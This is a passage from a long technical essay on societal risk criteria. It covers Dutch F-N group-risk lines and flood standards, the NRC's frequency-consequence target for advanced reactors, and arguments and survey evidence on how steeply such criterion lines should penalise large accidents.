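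This was awkward because a filling station is a simple installation, while a chemical complex may have a hundred installations. If each of those were as dangerous as a filling station that just meets the line, together they would cause an accident with 10 or more deaths once in 1,000 years, which is 100 times the limit for the complex. A hundred separate filling stations would cause just as many such accidents, but each station would meet the limit.

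DEGAS could find no public debate about the slope and only one argument for it, that society minds one accident with 100 deaths more than 100 accidents with one death each. DEGAS was not convinced. A slope of -1 already requires an accident with 100 deaths to be 100 times rarer than one with one death, while the Dutch line requires it to be 10,000 times rarer. DEGAS asked whether Dutch citizens were really 100 times more cautious than British ones.

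Jonkman and colleagues give a better defence. Many small accidents can pass almost unnoticed while a large one shocks a nation, and psychologists have found that a risk's potential for catastrophe affects how people perceive it. This is a reason to give large accidents some extra weight, but it doesn't show that the slope should be -2 rather than, say, -1.3.

### An orientation value

The 1988–89 policy described the group risk line as a limit, but the line later became weaker guidance. Tweede Kamer (1996), a government policy document on transport sent to the lower house of parliament, has a limit for individual risk but only an "orienting value" for group risk. *Groepsrisico chemie sterk afgenomen*, a report from the environment ministry (Ministerie van VROM), also describes group risk for chemical plants as an orientation value with no hard legal limits.

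By contrast, a 2004 decree gave the criteria for individual risk legal status and required authorities to refuse any permit that would put homes or other vulnerable buildings where the yearly risk of death exceeded one in a million. Even this limit was hard to meet everywhere. *Coping rationally with risks*, a report from RIVM, the national public health institute, counted at least 37,000 residents living above the limit, 14,000 of them near LPG stations.

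A council could approve a block of flats near a chemical plant even if the extra residents would raise the plant's F-N curve to twice the orientation value, but it had to give its reasons. TU Delft notes that authorities had to justify the risk even when the curve stayed below the orientation value. The value therefore did not determine the decision, but it did require authorities to explain a choice that might otherwise have gone unexamined.

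There was also a technical reason to be flexible. Jonkman and colleagues report that the calculated risk of rare industrial accidents can vary by orders of magnitude depending on the model and the analyst's judgement. The government responded by prescribing a single model with little room for interpretation. This made the results consistent, which matters when a permit depends on them, but analysts were less able to use what they knew about a particular site. According to DEGAS, the government's advisers on hazardous substances called the outcome sham safety based on "ritual calculations" in 2010.

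### A factory line for an airport

Amsterdam's airport, Schiphol, is surrounded by towns, so a plane crash can kill many people on the ground. In a 2005 review of Dutch risk policy, J. K. Vrijling, an engineer at Delft, and his colleagues found that the airport's risk exceeded the line for hazardous installations. The government said that the criterion didn't apply to Schiphol, and the reviewers dismissed this as a new policy.

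The line would be very hard for any large airport to meet. It allows a crash that kills 40 people on the ground only once in 1.6 million years, however many flights the airport handles.

Schaerlaekens (2025), an official in the Flemish government, argues in *Can the theory of risk evaluation and management be applied to land-use* that the comparison was a mistake, because whether a level of risk is acceptable depends on the alternatives. Planners can often keep new houses away from a chemical plant at little cost, so a strict standard makes sense there. If a site exceeds the standard, somebody has missed an easy chance to avoid a risk, but the site is not necessarily too dangerous. An airport is a much larger activity with different benefits and alternatives, so the same standard doesn't apply.

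I think Schaerlaekens is right about Schiphol, but his argument is hard to limit to that case, since any large operator can claim that its activity is valuable and has no good alternative. He partly accepts this. He would keep a common criterion for companies that handle large quantities of dangerous substances, for the same reason that a racing driver has to obey the ordinary speed limit.

The government gave a different reason for leaving aviation out. In 2003 it considered group risk standards for airports and decided that the model of where aircraft crash was too unreliable. DEGAS reports that only 75 of more than 1,600 accidents worldwide were relevant to Dutch conditions, and 66 of those happened on or close to the runway. That left nine accidents from which to estimate the risk to people living nearby.

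Schaerlaekens thinks Flanders made the reverse mistake by applying its criterion for large chemical sites to filling stations and wind turbines. The Flemish line also stops at 1,000 deaths, so a site that could kill more people fails however unlikely such an accident is. Critics find it illogical to add such a cut-off to a method based on probability. Schaerlaekens defends the cut-off with the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's rule of first ignoring unrealistic possibilities and then avoiding every catastrophe that remains. But a site can then pass or fail depending on which accidents the analyst dismisses as unrealistic, and Schaerlaekens admits that this is hard to decide.

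### Starting from a national limit

Like Britain's limit for each nuclear plant, the Dutch line applied to each site separately, so the national risk could grow with the number of sites. If 1,000 sites sit exactly on the line, the country can expect an accident with 10 or more deaths once every 100 years. With 2,000 sites, it can expect one every 50 years.

Vrijling and a Dutch advisory committee on flood defences therefore proposed to start with the whole country. As TU Delft sets it out, their criterion is

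E(N) + kσ(N) ≤ 100β,

where E(N) is the expected number of deaths per year from an activity and σ(N) is the standard deviation. The constant k, with a proposed value of 3, sets how heavily the variation counts. The policy factor β is larger for risks that people choose and benefit from. It is 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving and 0.01 for living near a factory.

With k = 3, this criterion gives the imaginary plant with the large accidents a score of about 10 and the other a score of 0.64, even though both have the same expected fatalities.

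A limit for each site follows in a few steps. Suppose there are M independent sites, and each has a small yearly probability p of an accident that kills N people. Then

E = MpN and σ ≈ N√(Mp).

For rare accidents kσ is much larger than E, so E can be dropped. The criterion becomes kN√(Mp) ≤ 100β, or

p ≤ C/N², with C = (100β / k√M)².

The slope of -2 comes from the standard deviation. With k = 3, M = 1,000 and β = 0.03, C is 0.001, which gives the Dutch line. At 100 deaths, the 1,000 sites would have a combined average of 0.01 deaths a year and a standard deviation of 1, which gives a score of 3.01, just over the limit of 3.

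This result gives the Dutch line weaker support than it appears to. The match requires β = 0.03, but TU Delft's table gives 0.01 for factories, which would make the line nine times stricter. The slope also depends on using the standard deviation as the penalty for large accidents, and someone who doubts that such accidents deserve a penalty has no reason to accept that choice.

### Dikes

The method had more influence on flood protection. The Netherlands has about 100 dike rings, areas enclosed by flood defences and high ground. With M = 100 and β = 0.1, the formula gives a line of 0.11/N², about 110 times more lenient than the line for factories.

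Real flood risk is far above both lines. For IJsselmonde, an area in the south-west, Jonkman and colleagues estimated one flood in 4,000 years, with 1,341 deaths on average. The factory line would allow an accident of that size once in 1.8 billion years, and the flood line once in 16 million.

The formula also assumes that sites fail independently, which is reasonable for filling stations but not for dikes in the same storm. In 1953 the sea broke through in about 140 places, across about ten of today's dike rings. If all 100 rings always flooded together, the standard deviation would be ten times larger and the line would have to be 100 times stricter.

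The government used the curves to help set new standards instead of imposing a line on each dike ring. *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands*, a textbook chapter, describes how planners compared an F-N curve for the whole country with limit lines for several values of β. With the existing defences, the national curve was above the levels the method usually treats as acceptable. Stricter standards brought it below the line for β = 1, the most lenient value proposed for floods. Planners then proposed extra protection for six areas where a flood could kill especially many people.

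The resulting standards, in force since 2017, set maximum failure probabilities for stretches of dike, so engineers can apply them without using an F-N curve. They are expected to make a flood with more than 100 deaths 15 to 20 times less likely.

Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, pointed out that the two policies were inconsistent, because the factory line gave extra weight to large accidents while the cost-benefit studies for dikes counted every death equally. He still opposed using one line for everything, because he thought a societal criterion should depend on the cost of reducing the risk, which differs between activities. Fairness between people, he argued, is a matter for individual risk.

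### Did the steeper line make the Netherlands safer?

The gap between the two countries depends on which lines are compared. DEGAS put it at a factor of 100 for 100 deaths, because its Dutch line starts at once in 10,000 years for 10 deaths. That matches the 1996 value for each kilometre of a transport route, which is ten times more lenient than the line for sites. Against Britain's older 1991 line, the gap is a factor of 10,000.

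In *Tolerable or Acceptable*, Ale (2005) compared the two systems and was surprised to find that land use and levels of risk were very similar. The difference in criteria alone would suggest that Dutch chemical plants were far safer, or much farther from houses. Ale warned that criteria have to be read in their legal and historical context, and that even identical numbers can mean different things in the two countries.

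The legal difference probably explains part of this. Dutch councils could exceed the line if they justified the decision, while British operators had to keep reducing risks even below the limit, so the Dutch system was less strict than its line suggested and the British system stricter. Individual risk may explain more. Both countries used one in a million a year as an important boundary for housing, although the British figure is the risk of receiving a dangerous dose and the Dutch figure is the risk of death. If that boundary decided where most houses were built, the slope of the F-N line would have had little effect on their location.

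Ale's finding is a good reason not to judge a country's safety by its criterion line. The steep line may still have had an effect, since nobody knows what Dutch councils would have approved without it.

### The 2024 change in the law

By then many officials had found the curve hard to work with. A report on group risk by the Ministerie van VROM attributes this partly to group risk being neither a single number nor a contour on a map. On 1 January 2024 the Environment and Planning Act replaced the old decrees on hazardous sites. The one-in-a-million limit on individual risk remains, but "attention areas" have taken over the main role of the F-N line.

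An attention area is a zone where people indoors need extra measures to be sufficiently protected from an accident. Fire, explosion and toxic clouds have separate areas. For most industrial activities, the boundary is where the heat, blast or toxic dose inside a building reaches a value set in the rules. Main transport routes have fixed distances instead. A 2026 draft decree, Ministerie van IenW's *Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid*, would add toxic cloud areas of 300 metres along these routes.

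Inside an attention area, the council must still take group risk into account when it allows new buildings, but it no longer has to compare a calculated curve with the orientation value. According to Post (2023), the council can meet this duty by allowing no buildings there, requiring measures to protect people, or limiting how many people are present.

In its explanation of the draft decree, the ministry says that the old method expressed safety as an "abstract curve" from a complex calculation, and that councils often considered it too late in the planning process. Some useful measures, such as turning a building so that its escape routes led away from the plant or improving access for fire engines, didn't change the calculated group-risk curve.

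Despite these advantages, the map leaves out information that the curve contained. A council can see that a proposed office is inside an explosion area, but it can't tell from the boundary how many people an explosion would kill or how often to expect one. Two offices in the same area, one for 50 people and one for 2,000, would look the same on the map.

The F-N line has not disappeared completely. The province of South Holland, which includes the port of Rotterdam, kept the line in its policy rules under the new Act. Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Een overzicht van de veranderingen tussen de huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels* shows that the new rules define group risk and the orientation value, which the province uses as a reference value. The old rules only referred to national legislation for these definitions.

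## How do frequency-consequence targets work in advanced reactor licensing?

In 2020, the NRC endorsed a frequency-consequence line for licensing advanced reactors. Its slope is close to the one Farmer chose in 1967. The horizontal axis shows the radiation dose to a person at the edge of the site, instead of the iodine release Farmer used or the number of deaths used in the Dutch F-N line.

### Reactors without a core to melt

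Most power reactors have solid fuel in metal tubes and use ordinary water as coolant. Core damage frequency suits these "light water" reactors because their fuel has to overheat badly before much radioactive material can escape, but it suits other designs less well.

The Molten Salt Reactor Experiment, a test reactor at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the 1960s, ran on uranium dissolved in liquid salt at about 650°C, so its core was normally molten. An analyst also has to consider releases from outside the core, from the tank that the salt drains into.

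Some gas-cooled reactors use small coated fuel particles that each contain their own radioactive material. If the core overheats, more particles may fail as the temperature rises, and there is no obvious point at which to call the core damaged. In PRISM, a design cooled by liquid sodium, the fuel can be damaged in the ordinary sense. But when analysts traced what could follow the failure of a coolant pump, they estimated that accidents with fuel damage would happen less than once in 2 million years. A designer can learn little from such a low core damage frequency about the more likely events that the plant has to survive.

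Moe and Afzali (2020) argue in *Modernization of Technical Requirements for Licensing of Advanced Non-Light Water Reactors* that a method for every type of reactor needs risk measures that don't depend on the technology. Dose outside the plant is one such measure, since an analyst can estimate it for any design.

### From a helium-cooled design to the NRC's endorsement

In the mid-1980s the US Department of Energy was developing the MHTGR, a plant with four small helium-cooled reactors. Its designers used a PRA to choose the accidents for the licence review, and plotted each one on a graph of frequency against dose. Exelon, an American power company, proposed a version of this approach for another gas-cooled reactor in 2002, and the Department of Energy revised it for the Next Generation Nuclear Plant (NGNP). Metzroth (2021), in *Implementing NEI 18-04 Process for Xe-100*, traces the current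 method to three problems in licensing the NGNP: which accidents to analyse, how to classify equipment, and how to judge whether the plant has enough layers of protection.

The NRC explored a similar line in a 2007 feasibility study, NUREG-1860. The main difference was that NUREG-1860 counted accidents per reactor-year, while the NGNP team counted them per plant-year, for all the reactors in the plant together. Designers have proposed plants with up to 12 small reactors, and in a plant with 12, an accident with a frequency of 0.00001 per reactor-year would have a frequency of 0.00012 per plant-year. Studying one reactor at a time also can't properly represent an earthquake that damages several, a problem that was hard to ignore after several reactors failed together at Fukushima in 2011.

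The present version of the frequency-consequence target came from the Licensing Modernization Project, which the power company Southern Company led with government funding. The industry's association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), published the method as *Risk-Informed Performance-Based Technology Inclusive Guidance for Advanced Reactor Licensing Basis Development* (NEI 18-04, 2019). The NRC proposed to endorse it "with clarifications" in a 2019 Federal Register notice. In June 2020, the NRC endorsed a revised version in Regulatory Guide 1.233 as "one acceptable method", so a designer may propose another.

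### The points that fix the line

Five points, joined by straight lines on logarithmic axes, define the frequency-consequence target. The table compares it with the earlier NGNP line.

| Frequency per plant-year | Dose on the target (rem) | Frequency × dose | Dose on the NGNP line (rem) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1, jumping to 2.5 |
| 0.0001 | 25 | 0.0025 | 25, jumping to 300 |
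| 0.0000005 | 750 | 0.000375 | 750 |

Moe and Afzali took most of the doses in the target from existing rules. The NRC limits the yearly dose to a member of the public to 0.1 rem. At 1 rem, American guidelines call for protective measures such as sheltering. The limit for a design basis accident is 25 rem. A dose of 750 rem would very probably be fatal. The target allows it at a frequency of 5 in 10 million per year, which is also the NRC's limit on the average neighbour's risk of early death. This is cautious because only somebody at the site boundary and directly downwind would receive the full dose.

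The slope between two points is the ratio of the logarithms. From 1 to 25 rem, its size is

log(0.01 / 0.0001) / log(25 / 1) = 2 / 1.40 = 1.43,

and from 25 to 750 rem it is

log(0.0001 / 0.0000005) / log(750 / 25) = 2.30 / 1.48 = 1.56.

The two lines have slopes of -1.43 and -1.56. A single straight line from 1 to 750 rem would have a slope of -1.50, the same as Farmer's. The match is deliberate, since Moe and Afzali cite his line and wanted the target to reflect aversion to large accidents. The slope is steeper than -1.5 only above 25 rem, although they write in one place that it is steeper throughout this range.

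The target's steep slope is hard to reconcile with another of their aims. They quote the NRC's review plan, which calls for roughly equal risk, defined as frequency times consequence, from all the events in a plant's design. On the target, this product falls by a factor of 267 from the top row of the table to the bottom.

The target also removed the jumps in the NGNP line. An accident with a dose of 200 rem and a frequency of 0.00011 a year is above the NGNP line. A small design change that cuts the frequency to 0.00009 a year would put the accident below the line, although the risk would hardly change. On the new target, the highest permitted frequency for 200 rem is about 0.000004 a year, and a slight change in frequency never changes the permitted dose by much. Moe and Afzali point out that Britain's nuclear targets still have such jumps.

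The revision loosened the line for events expected once in 10 to 100 years, raising the permitted dose from 0.1 to 1 rem. Moe and Afzali justify this by citing the NRC's guidance for light water reactors, which allows higher doses from the less frequent of these events. The new line is mostly stricter for rarer accidents, but Moe and Afzali did not expect the change to cause any difficulty for advanced designs.

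### Working through a helium leak

The method starts with the PRA, which may contain thousands of accident sequences. Analysts group them into event sequence families. The members of a family start in a similar way, challenge the same safety functions and end in the same condition, with a similar release if there is one. Analysts add up the frequencies within each family and place it in one of three categories:

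- Anticipated operational occurrences have a frequency of at least 0.01 per plant-year, so the plant should expect them during its life.
- Design basis events have a frequency between 0.0001 and 0.01.
- Beyond design basis events have a frequency between 0.0000005 and 0.0001.

Splitting an accident into pieces can bring each piece under Farmer's line, so the method groups accident sequences into families. Moe and Afzali tell analysts to combine sequences as far as possible without hiding differences in how the plant responds. At a plant with four reactors, the same accident at any one reactor belongs to a single family, and an accident at several reactors at once belongs to another. Two analysts may still disagree about whether two responses are similar.

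A small helium leak at the MHTGR shows the remaining steps. The hole is less than 0.05 square inches (about 30 square millimetres), and the analysts expected 0.22 such leaks per plant-year, or one every four or five years. Normally the reactor shuts down and pumped cooling continues. In one family, the main cooling system and its backup fail, and heat leaves through the reactor vessel to a passive cooling system in the surrounding cavity. A small amount of radioactive material escapes into the reactor building. This family has a frequency of 0.0003 per plant-year, so both cooling systems fail after about one leak in 730.

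At a frequency of 0.0003, the family is a design basis event. The frequency for each of the four reactors separately is about 0.00008, which would put it beyond the design basis. Counting by plant therefore puts this accident in the stricter category.

Frequencies this low are uncertain, so analysts also check the 5th and 95th percentiles. If the range between them crosses a boundary between categories, they have to evaluate the family in both. Suppose the leak's frequency has a lognormal distribution with a mean of 0.0003 and a 95th percentile 100 times its 5th. The range then runs from about 0.00001 to 0.001, so analysts would have to evaluate the family as both a design basis event and a beyond design basis event. The rule matters most for a family with a mean just below 0.0001, because an imprecise estimate can then lead to stricter treatment.

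The next step is to plot the family's mean frequency against its mean dose at the site boundary, usually over 30 days, with uncertainty bounds around the point. At a frequency of 0.0003, the target line is at 11.6 rem, and any lower dose is within the target.

A family below the line is still "risk-significant", meaning it deserves closer attention, if its dose is more than 0.0025 rem and its frequency is at least 1% of the target frequency for that dose. For the helium leak, which has a frequency of 0.0003, the dividing point is 1 rem. Just above 1 rem, the target frequency is 0.01, and 1% of that is 0.0001, which is lower than the leak's frequency. Just below 1 rem, the target frequency is 0.1, and 1% of that is 0.001, which is higher than the leak's frequency. So the leak would be risk-significant at 5 rem, even though it met the target, but not at 0.5 rem.

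The MHTGR's original assessment used an older limit line, and every family was far below it. Many of the more likely families caused no release, but they still had to be on the list because they show which equipment prevents one.

### Choosing the equipment

Designers use the families to decide which equipment is safety-related, the class with the strictest requirements. In the helium leak, once both pumped systems have failed, the passive cavity cooling system could remove heat from the core, or the concrete structure of the reactor building could absorb it. Both were available in every design basis event. The MHTGR team chose the cavity cooling system because nobody was sure how the concrete would degrade at high temperatures.

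The designers then turn each design basis event into a design basis accident by assuming that only safety-related equipment works. They must show that the 95th-percentile dose stays below 25 rem. The analysts estimated that this version of the helium leak would happen less than once in 100 million plant-years, making it at least 30,000 times rarer than the original family, but it must still meet the limit. As in the old approach, a plant still passes or fails partly on a few accidents chosen in advance, but designers now use the PRA to help choose them.

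Finally, the team checks defence in depth, the principle that a plant should have several layers of protection in case one fails. They look for uncertainties that the PRA has not captured and may add equipment or change operating procedures in response. The traditional rules required designers to assume the worst single equipment failure on top of the initiating event. Moe and Afzali consider this unnecessary for advanced reactors, because the designs combine several kinds of safety feature and the team checks their defence in depth separately.

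Much still depends on how well the PRA estimates the chance that several safety features fail together. At PRISM, an electromagnetic pump fails about once a year, and the reactor must then shut down. The analysts estimated that the main shutdown system fails once in 10,000 demands, mostly because of software faults. A second digital system, on a separate platform, takes over if the main one fails. If the second system has the same failure rate and the two are independent, both would fail about once in 100 million years. But if just 1% of the main system's failures also disabled the second, both would fail once in a million years, which is twice the minimum frequency for the beyond design basis category. Engineers have little operating experience to show which case is closer to the truth, and a mistake could leave a serious accident off the graph.

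Moe and Afzali reduce this problem by keeping rarer sequences in the PRA. Analysts check them for "cliff-edge effects", in which a slightly less likely accident is far more harmful. They also count a family of sequences as beyond the design basis if its mean frequency is below the cutoff but its 95th percentile frequency is above it. Neither measure helps with failures left out of the PRA.

### Adding the accidents together

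A plant can meet the target for every family of events and still be too dangerous overall, so the method also has three cumulative targets for the whole plant. Two are the NRC's 1986 health objectives for early death and cancer. The third is that events giving a dose above 0.1 rem at the site boundary should occur no more than once a year in total. It covers frequent events that are too small to affect either health objective.

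The extra targets are necessary because a plant can miss them even when each family passes on its own. For example, a plant might have 11 families, each with a dose of 0.9 rem and a frequency of 0.1 a year. The target frequency at 0.9 rem is 0.11 a year, so every family passes. Together, however, the families produce doses above 0.1 rem 1.1 times a year, so the plant misses the dose target.

The same can happen with severe accidents. Twenty families at the lowest point of the line, each with a frequency of 5 in 10 million a year, would together cause a release once in 100,000 years. If each release gave the average person within a mile a 10% chance of early death, one family would contribute a tenth of the early-death limit, and all twenty would add up to twice the limit.

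In a 2004 letter about advanced reactors, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended applying the health objectives to the whole site, adding up the contributions of every reactor there. Moe and Afzali follow this advice for the reactors of one plant, but leave out any other plant on the same site. A new 12-reactor plant next to an old light water reactor would therefore be assessed as if it stood alone. The cumulative targets also don't limit how many people one accident may harm, because the dose is for one person and the health objectives are averages.

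### Why the target is not an acceptance limit

Moe and Afzali label the two sides of the line "increasing risk" and "decreasing risk" rather than "unacceptable" and "acceptable". The NRC does not usually treat risk estimates as a pass-or-fail test, and the estimates change as a design develops. Moe and Afzali want designers and reviewers to use the target to find the accidents that need most attention. Designers can also use the distance between the line and a plant's accidents to show how much safer the plant is than it needs to be, which the NRC expects of advanced reactors.

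Plant owners expect to restart a reactor after a common fault, so they may find fuel damage unacceptable even if the dose is small enough to keep the event below the line.

In practice, the target line constrains designs more than its labels suggest. Designers have to identify the features that keep each family of event sequences below the line and set performance requirements for them. The 25-rem limit for design basis accidents is mandatory regardless. A team whose design has an accident well above the line would probably have to change the design or give the NRC a very good reason not to.

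The flexibility is sensible because no PRA is precise enough to distinguish a dose of 11 rem from one of 12, but nobody can say in advance how far above the line is too far. Canada's 1978 proposal set a fixed limit for each dose band, which was cruder but easier to enforce.

### Trials on new designs

Developers tried the method in table-top exercises on several designs, including PRISM, X-energy's gas-cooled Xe-100 and Westinghouse's small eVinci reactor. Another exercise used the old Oak Ridge molten salt reactor, because its design was public and it had five years of operating records. A systematic search for that reactor's hazards gave analysts enough information to start building a PRA, although the list of accidents was incomplete.

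PRISM's analysts began with a PRA designed to find accidents that release radioactive material. It omitted some events that would challenge the plant's safety systems without causing a release, so the first list of design basis accidents was too short. Moe and Afzali conclude that a PRA works better for choosing these accidents if analysts plan for that use from the start. By 2021 X-energy was applying the method to the Xe-100, as Metzroth describes.

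These exercises are good evidence that engineers can apply the method to very different reactors, but weaker evidence that it would identify a bad design, because the plants with published results, the MHTGR and PRISM, were both far below their target lines.

### Part 53 and the 2025 executive order

The NRC published Part 53, its new licensing rule for commercial reactors, on 30 March 2026 (American Action Forum, *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule Overview and Implications*). It had received 915 comments on the 2024 proposal (NRC, 2026). The rule is optional, so applicants can still use the older Parts 50 and 52 (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026).

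PRA has a larger role under Part 53 than under the older rules. It is central to classifying equipment and to planning for emergencies and security, and it should cover accidents involving several reactors and the risks of unfamiliar fuels and coolants. But the NRC leaves the choice of a measure of total risk to applicants, who propose their own "comprehensive risk metrics" and associated performance objectives, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026). The commissioners had asked for this freedom when they rejected a draft that would have made the health objectives binding. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* lists the health objectives among the subjects that the NRC changed between the proposed and final rules.

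An applicant who already uses the NEI method could presumably offer its cumulative targets as the measure of total risk. Others may choose something simpler. Letting applicants choose makes it easier to license an unusual reactor, but plants could end up with different measures, leaving the public no direct way to compare them.

More changes may follow from Executive Order 14300, which ordered the reform of the NRC in 2025. In a 2026 notice about environmental reviews, the NRC refers to a "comprehensive review and reform of its regulations" under that order. Two of the doses that define the frequency-consequence target, 0.1 and 25 rem, come from those regulations. If the NRC changes either limit, it will also have to decide whether to redraw the target.

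## How steep should a criterion line be, and is it a coherent rule?

The British and Dutch criterion lines are versions of one formula. The highest frequency that a line allows for accidents with N or more deaths is

C(N) = L / N^α.

L is the limit for accidents with at least one death, and α sets how fast the limit falls as N grows. On logarithmic axes the line is straight with slope −α, because log C(N) = log L − α log N.

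Suppose a plant can kill at most 1,000 people in one accident and its F-N curve lies exactly on the line all the way. Its expected fatalities are the area under the curve, which is C(1) + C(2) + … + C(1,000). For the line 0.01/N, the British point from 2001 extended at a slope of -1, this is

0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) = 0.01 × 7.49 ≈ 0.075 deaths a year.

For 0.001/N², the Dutch line extended down to one death, it is

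0.001 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/1,000,000) = 0.001 × 1.64 ≈ 0.0016 deaths a year.

The Dutch total is about 45 times lower, with a factor of 10 coming from the lower L and only about 4.5 from the steeper slope. The slope affects the distribution of expected deaths across accident sizes more than it affects the total. Accidents with 100 or more deaths cause 44% of the expected deaths on the British line and about 1% on the Dutch one. Extending both lines to 10,000 deaths raises the British total to 0.098 and leaves the Dutch total almost unchanged.

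Other regulators have chosen many different lines. *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* (Spouge and Skjong, 2015), a review for the European Maritime Safety Agency, lists these upper limits, among others. The last column follows from the formulas.

| Activity | Deaths covered | Highest frequency per year | Limit at 100 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous sites, Hong Kong | 1 to 1,000 | 0.001/N | Once in 100,000 years |
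| Hazardous sites, Flanders | 10 to 1,000 | 0.01/N² | Once in 1 million years |
| Road tunnels, Czech Republic | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1/N | Once in 1,000 years |
| Road tunnels, Italy | 1 or more | 0.1/N | Once in 1,000 years |
| Road tunnels, Denmark | 1 or more | 0.4/N² | Once in 25,000 years |

A steep line can still be lenient. Denmark's tunnel line is steeper than Hong Kong's line for industrial sites, but it allows more frequent accidents at every size up to 400 deaths. A strict cut-off, such as the Flemish one at 1,000 deaths, can also matter more than the slope.

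### Is a slope of -1 neutral?

Engineers often call a slope of -1 "risk-neutral" and a steeper slope "risk-averse". On the line 0.01/N, which has a slope of -1, frequency times deaths is always 0.01. For a plant with only one possible accident, the line allows that accident once in 100 years if it kills one person, or once in 100,000 years if it kills 1,000. The limit is 0.01 expected deaths a year in both cases, so the line seems to count every death equally.

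This works only if each plant has a single size of accident. *F-N Criterion lines*, a set of slides by the engineering consultant Høj, compares such plants with one whose curve touches the line at every number of deaths. All of them just pass, but that plant has 0.075 expected deaths a year, 7.5 times as many as each of the others. A regulator who was really neutral would limit expected deaths directly.

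The word "averse" also covers two different attitudes. In economics, a risk-averse person prefers a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average. A risk-averse government would therefore choose exactly one accident with 100 deaths over a coin toss between no such accidents and two. A steep line expresses a preference for 100 separate deaths over one accident with 100 deaths. This differs from risk aversion in the economic sense because neither option involves uncertainty.

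Tim Bedford, a risk analyst, made the distinction formal in 2005, and Jongejan sets out his argument. Bedford counts the accidents of each size separately. If accidents with n deaths have a frequency f(n), and one such accident does an amount of harm w(n), the expected harm per year is approximately

Σ f(n) × w(n),

as long as the accidents are so rare that two of the same size almost never happen in one year. If a regulator sets w(n) = n^α, then α measures how much worse a large accident is than a small one. It gives no information about the regulator's attitude to uncertainty.

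Høj uses the same link between slope and harm to express the effect of a steeper line in money. He values preventing one death at 7 million Swiss francs. At a slope of -1, an accident with 1,000 deaths counts as 7 billion francs. At -2, each of those deaths counts 1,000 times as much, so the accident counts as 7 trillion. At -3, it counts as 7,000 trillion, many times the world's yearly output. These values are hard to defend as a measure of harm, but a regulator could still choose -2 for another reason, such as the low cost of keeping houses away from a plant.

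### Does the public want extra weight on large accidents?

After a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987, London Underground commissioned research into whether it should spend more to prevent a death in a large accident than in a small one. The economists Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes ran the main study in 1994, with 30 focus groups of people who travelled both by Underground and by car. *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013) reports that 67% of the 222 participants disagreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 20% agreed.

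The participants then chose between two safety schemes, each of which would prevent 25 to 30 deaths over 25 years. The scheme against small accidents was preferred by 46% and the scheme against large ones by 23%, while 31% thought them equally good. To measure how strong these preferences were, the researchers varied the numbers until each person found the schemes equally good. On average, a death in a large accident counted 0.98 times as much as one in a small accident.

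The researchers later changed how they averaged the answers. If half of a group values A at twice B and the other half values B at twice A, the group should be neutral, but the average ratio is 1.25 whether they calculate A/B or B/A. A method that corrects for this reduced the figure from 0.98 to 0.79.

This preference reflects more than how participants value a death. Many doubted that spending money to prevent large accidents would work, because the causes are so hard to predict, so someone who considers a large accident worse could still choose the other scheme.

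Experts had given a different answer. British Rail, drawing on a study of experienced decision-makers, valued preventing a death at £2 million where a risk was already high or affected many people who had little or no control over it. This was 2.8 times the figure for roads. The rail industry dropped the higher value in 2003, after two more surveys of the public. In the first, in 1998, 20% of 130 people thought the possibility of large accidents was a good reason to put rail safety ahead of road safety. In the second, after a train collision at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people, the share was still only 23% of 150 people.

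A larger pair of surveys in 2006, with almost 3,000 people, did find some extra weight for deaths in large accidents. A death in a large collision counted 1.18 times as much as the death of a single passenger in a train accident, and a death in a large tunnel fire counted 1.11 times as much. If the collision killed ten people, a weight of 1.18 per death would correspond to raising the number of deaths to the power of 1.07. A slope of -2 corresponds to a power of 2, which makes each of the ten deaths count ten times as much as a single death.

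People might also dread the kinds of accident that tend to be large. Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2007), in *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, tested this for HSE. They asked 78 people in small groups which of two risks of death they would rather see rise by 10 or 30 in 50 million. At first the participants knew only how common each risk was. Then they learned the causes, and the change in their answers showed how much they dreaded each one. They clearly dreaded train accidents and fires in public places, and hardly dreaded being hit by a car as a pedestrian. But train accidents and public fires are very rare, which made people less concerned about reducing them, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The researchers recommended the same value for preventing a death from any of these causes.

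That study was about dread and people's own safety, so it is only indirect evidence about accident size. In a review in the same report, Michael Spackman argues that the scale of an accident may matter more to people when they think as citizens than when they think about their own journeys. Jongejan also cites research showing that decision-makers usually give more weight to large accidents.

Surveys also work poorly for very low frequencies. For a Delft master's thesis, *The Cost of Risk Aversion*, Prevaes (2023) asked people to choose between uncertain flood outcomes. They became less sensitive as the outcomes grew larger, which is the reverse of the assumption behind a steep line. They also treated all probabilities below 1 in 100 as largely the same. Most of an F-N diagram lies below that level, so people's answers are a poor guide to whether an accident ten times as large should be ten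 or a hundred times rarer.

The British results are still good evidence that a slope of -2 doesn't represent what the public wants for accidents with tens of deaths, but they are much weaker evidence about accidents with thousands.

### Disruption and other indirect harm

A better reason for giving large accidents extra weight is that they can do harm that the number of deaths doesn't measure. Jongejan gives the argument that larger accidents increasingly affect a community's ability to function, both socially and economically. If 100 people from a village of 500 die in one accident, the school, the shops and the fire brigade may all lose people they depend on. A hundred deaths spread across a country would not have this effect.

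But the number of deaths is a poor measure of this kind of harm. A ferry accident that kills 100 tourists from 40 towns would appear at the same point on the graph as the disaster in the village. In 1984 the psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff criticised risk criteria that measure an accident's harm to society only by the number of deaths. Høj recommends estimating the indirect consequences of large accidents and adding them to the calculation.

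If, for example, an accident with 100 deaths also caused 2 billion francs of disruption, its total cost at his value of 7 million francs per death would be 2.7 billion francs instead of 0.7 billion. Each death would then count about 3.9 times as much, which corresponds to a slope of about -1.3. A slope of -2 would require 69 billion francs of disruption.

### Evans and Verlander's objections

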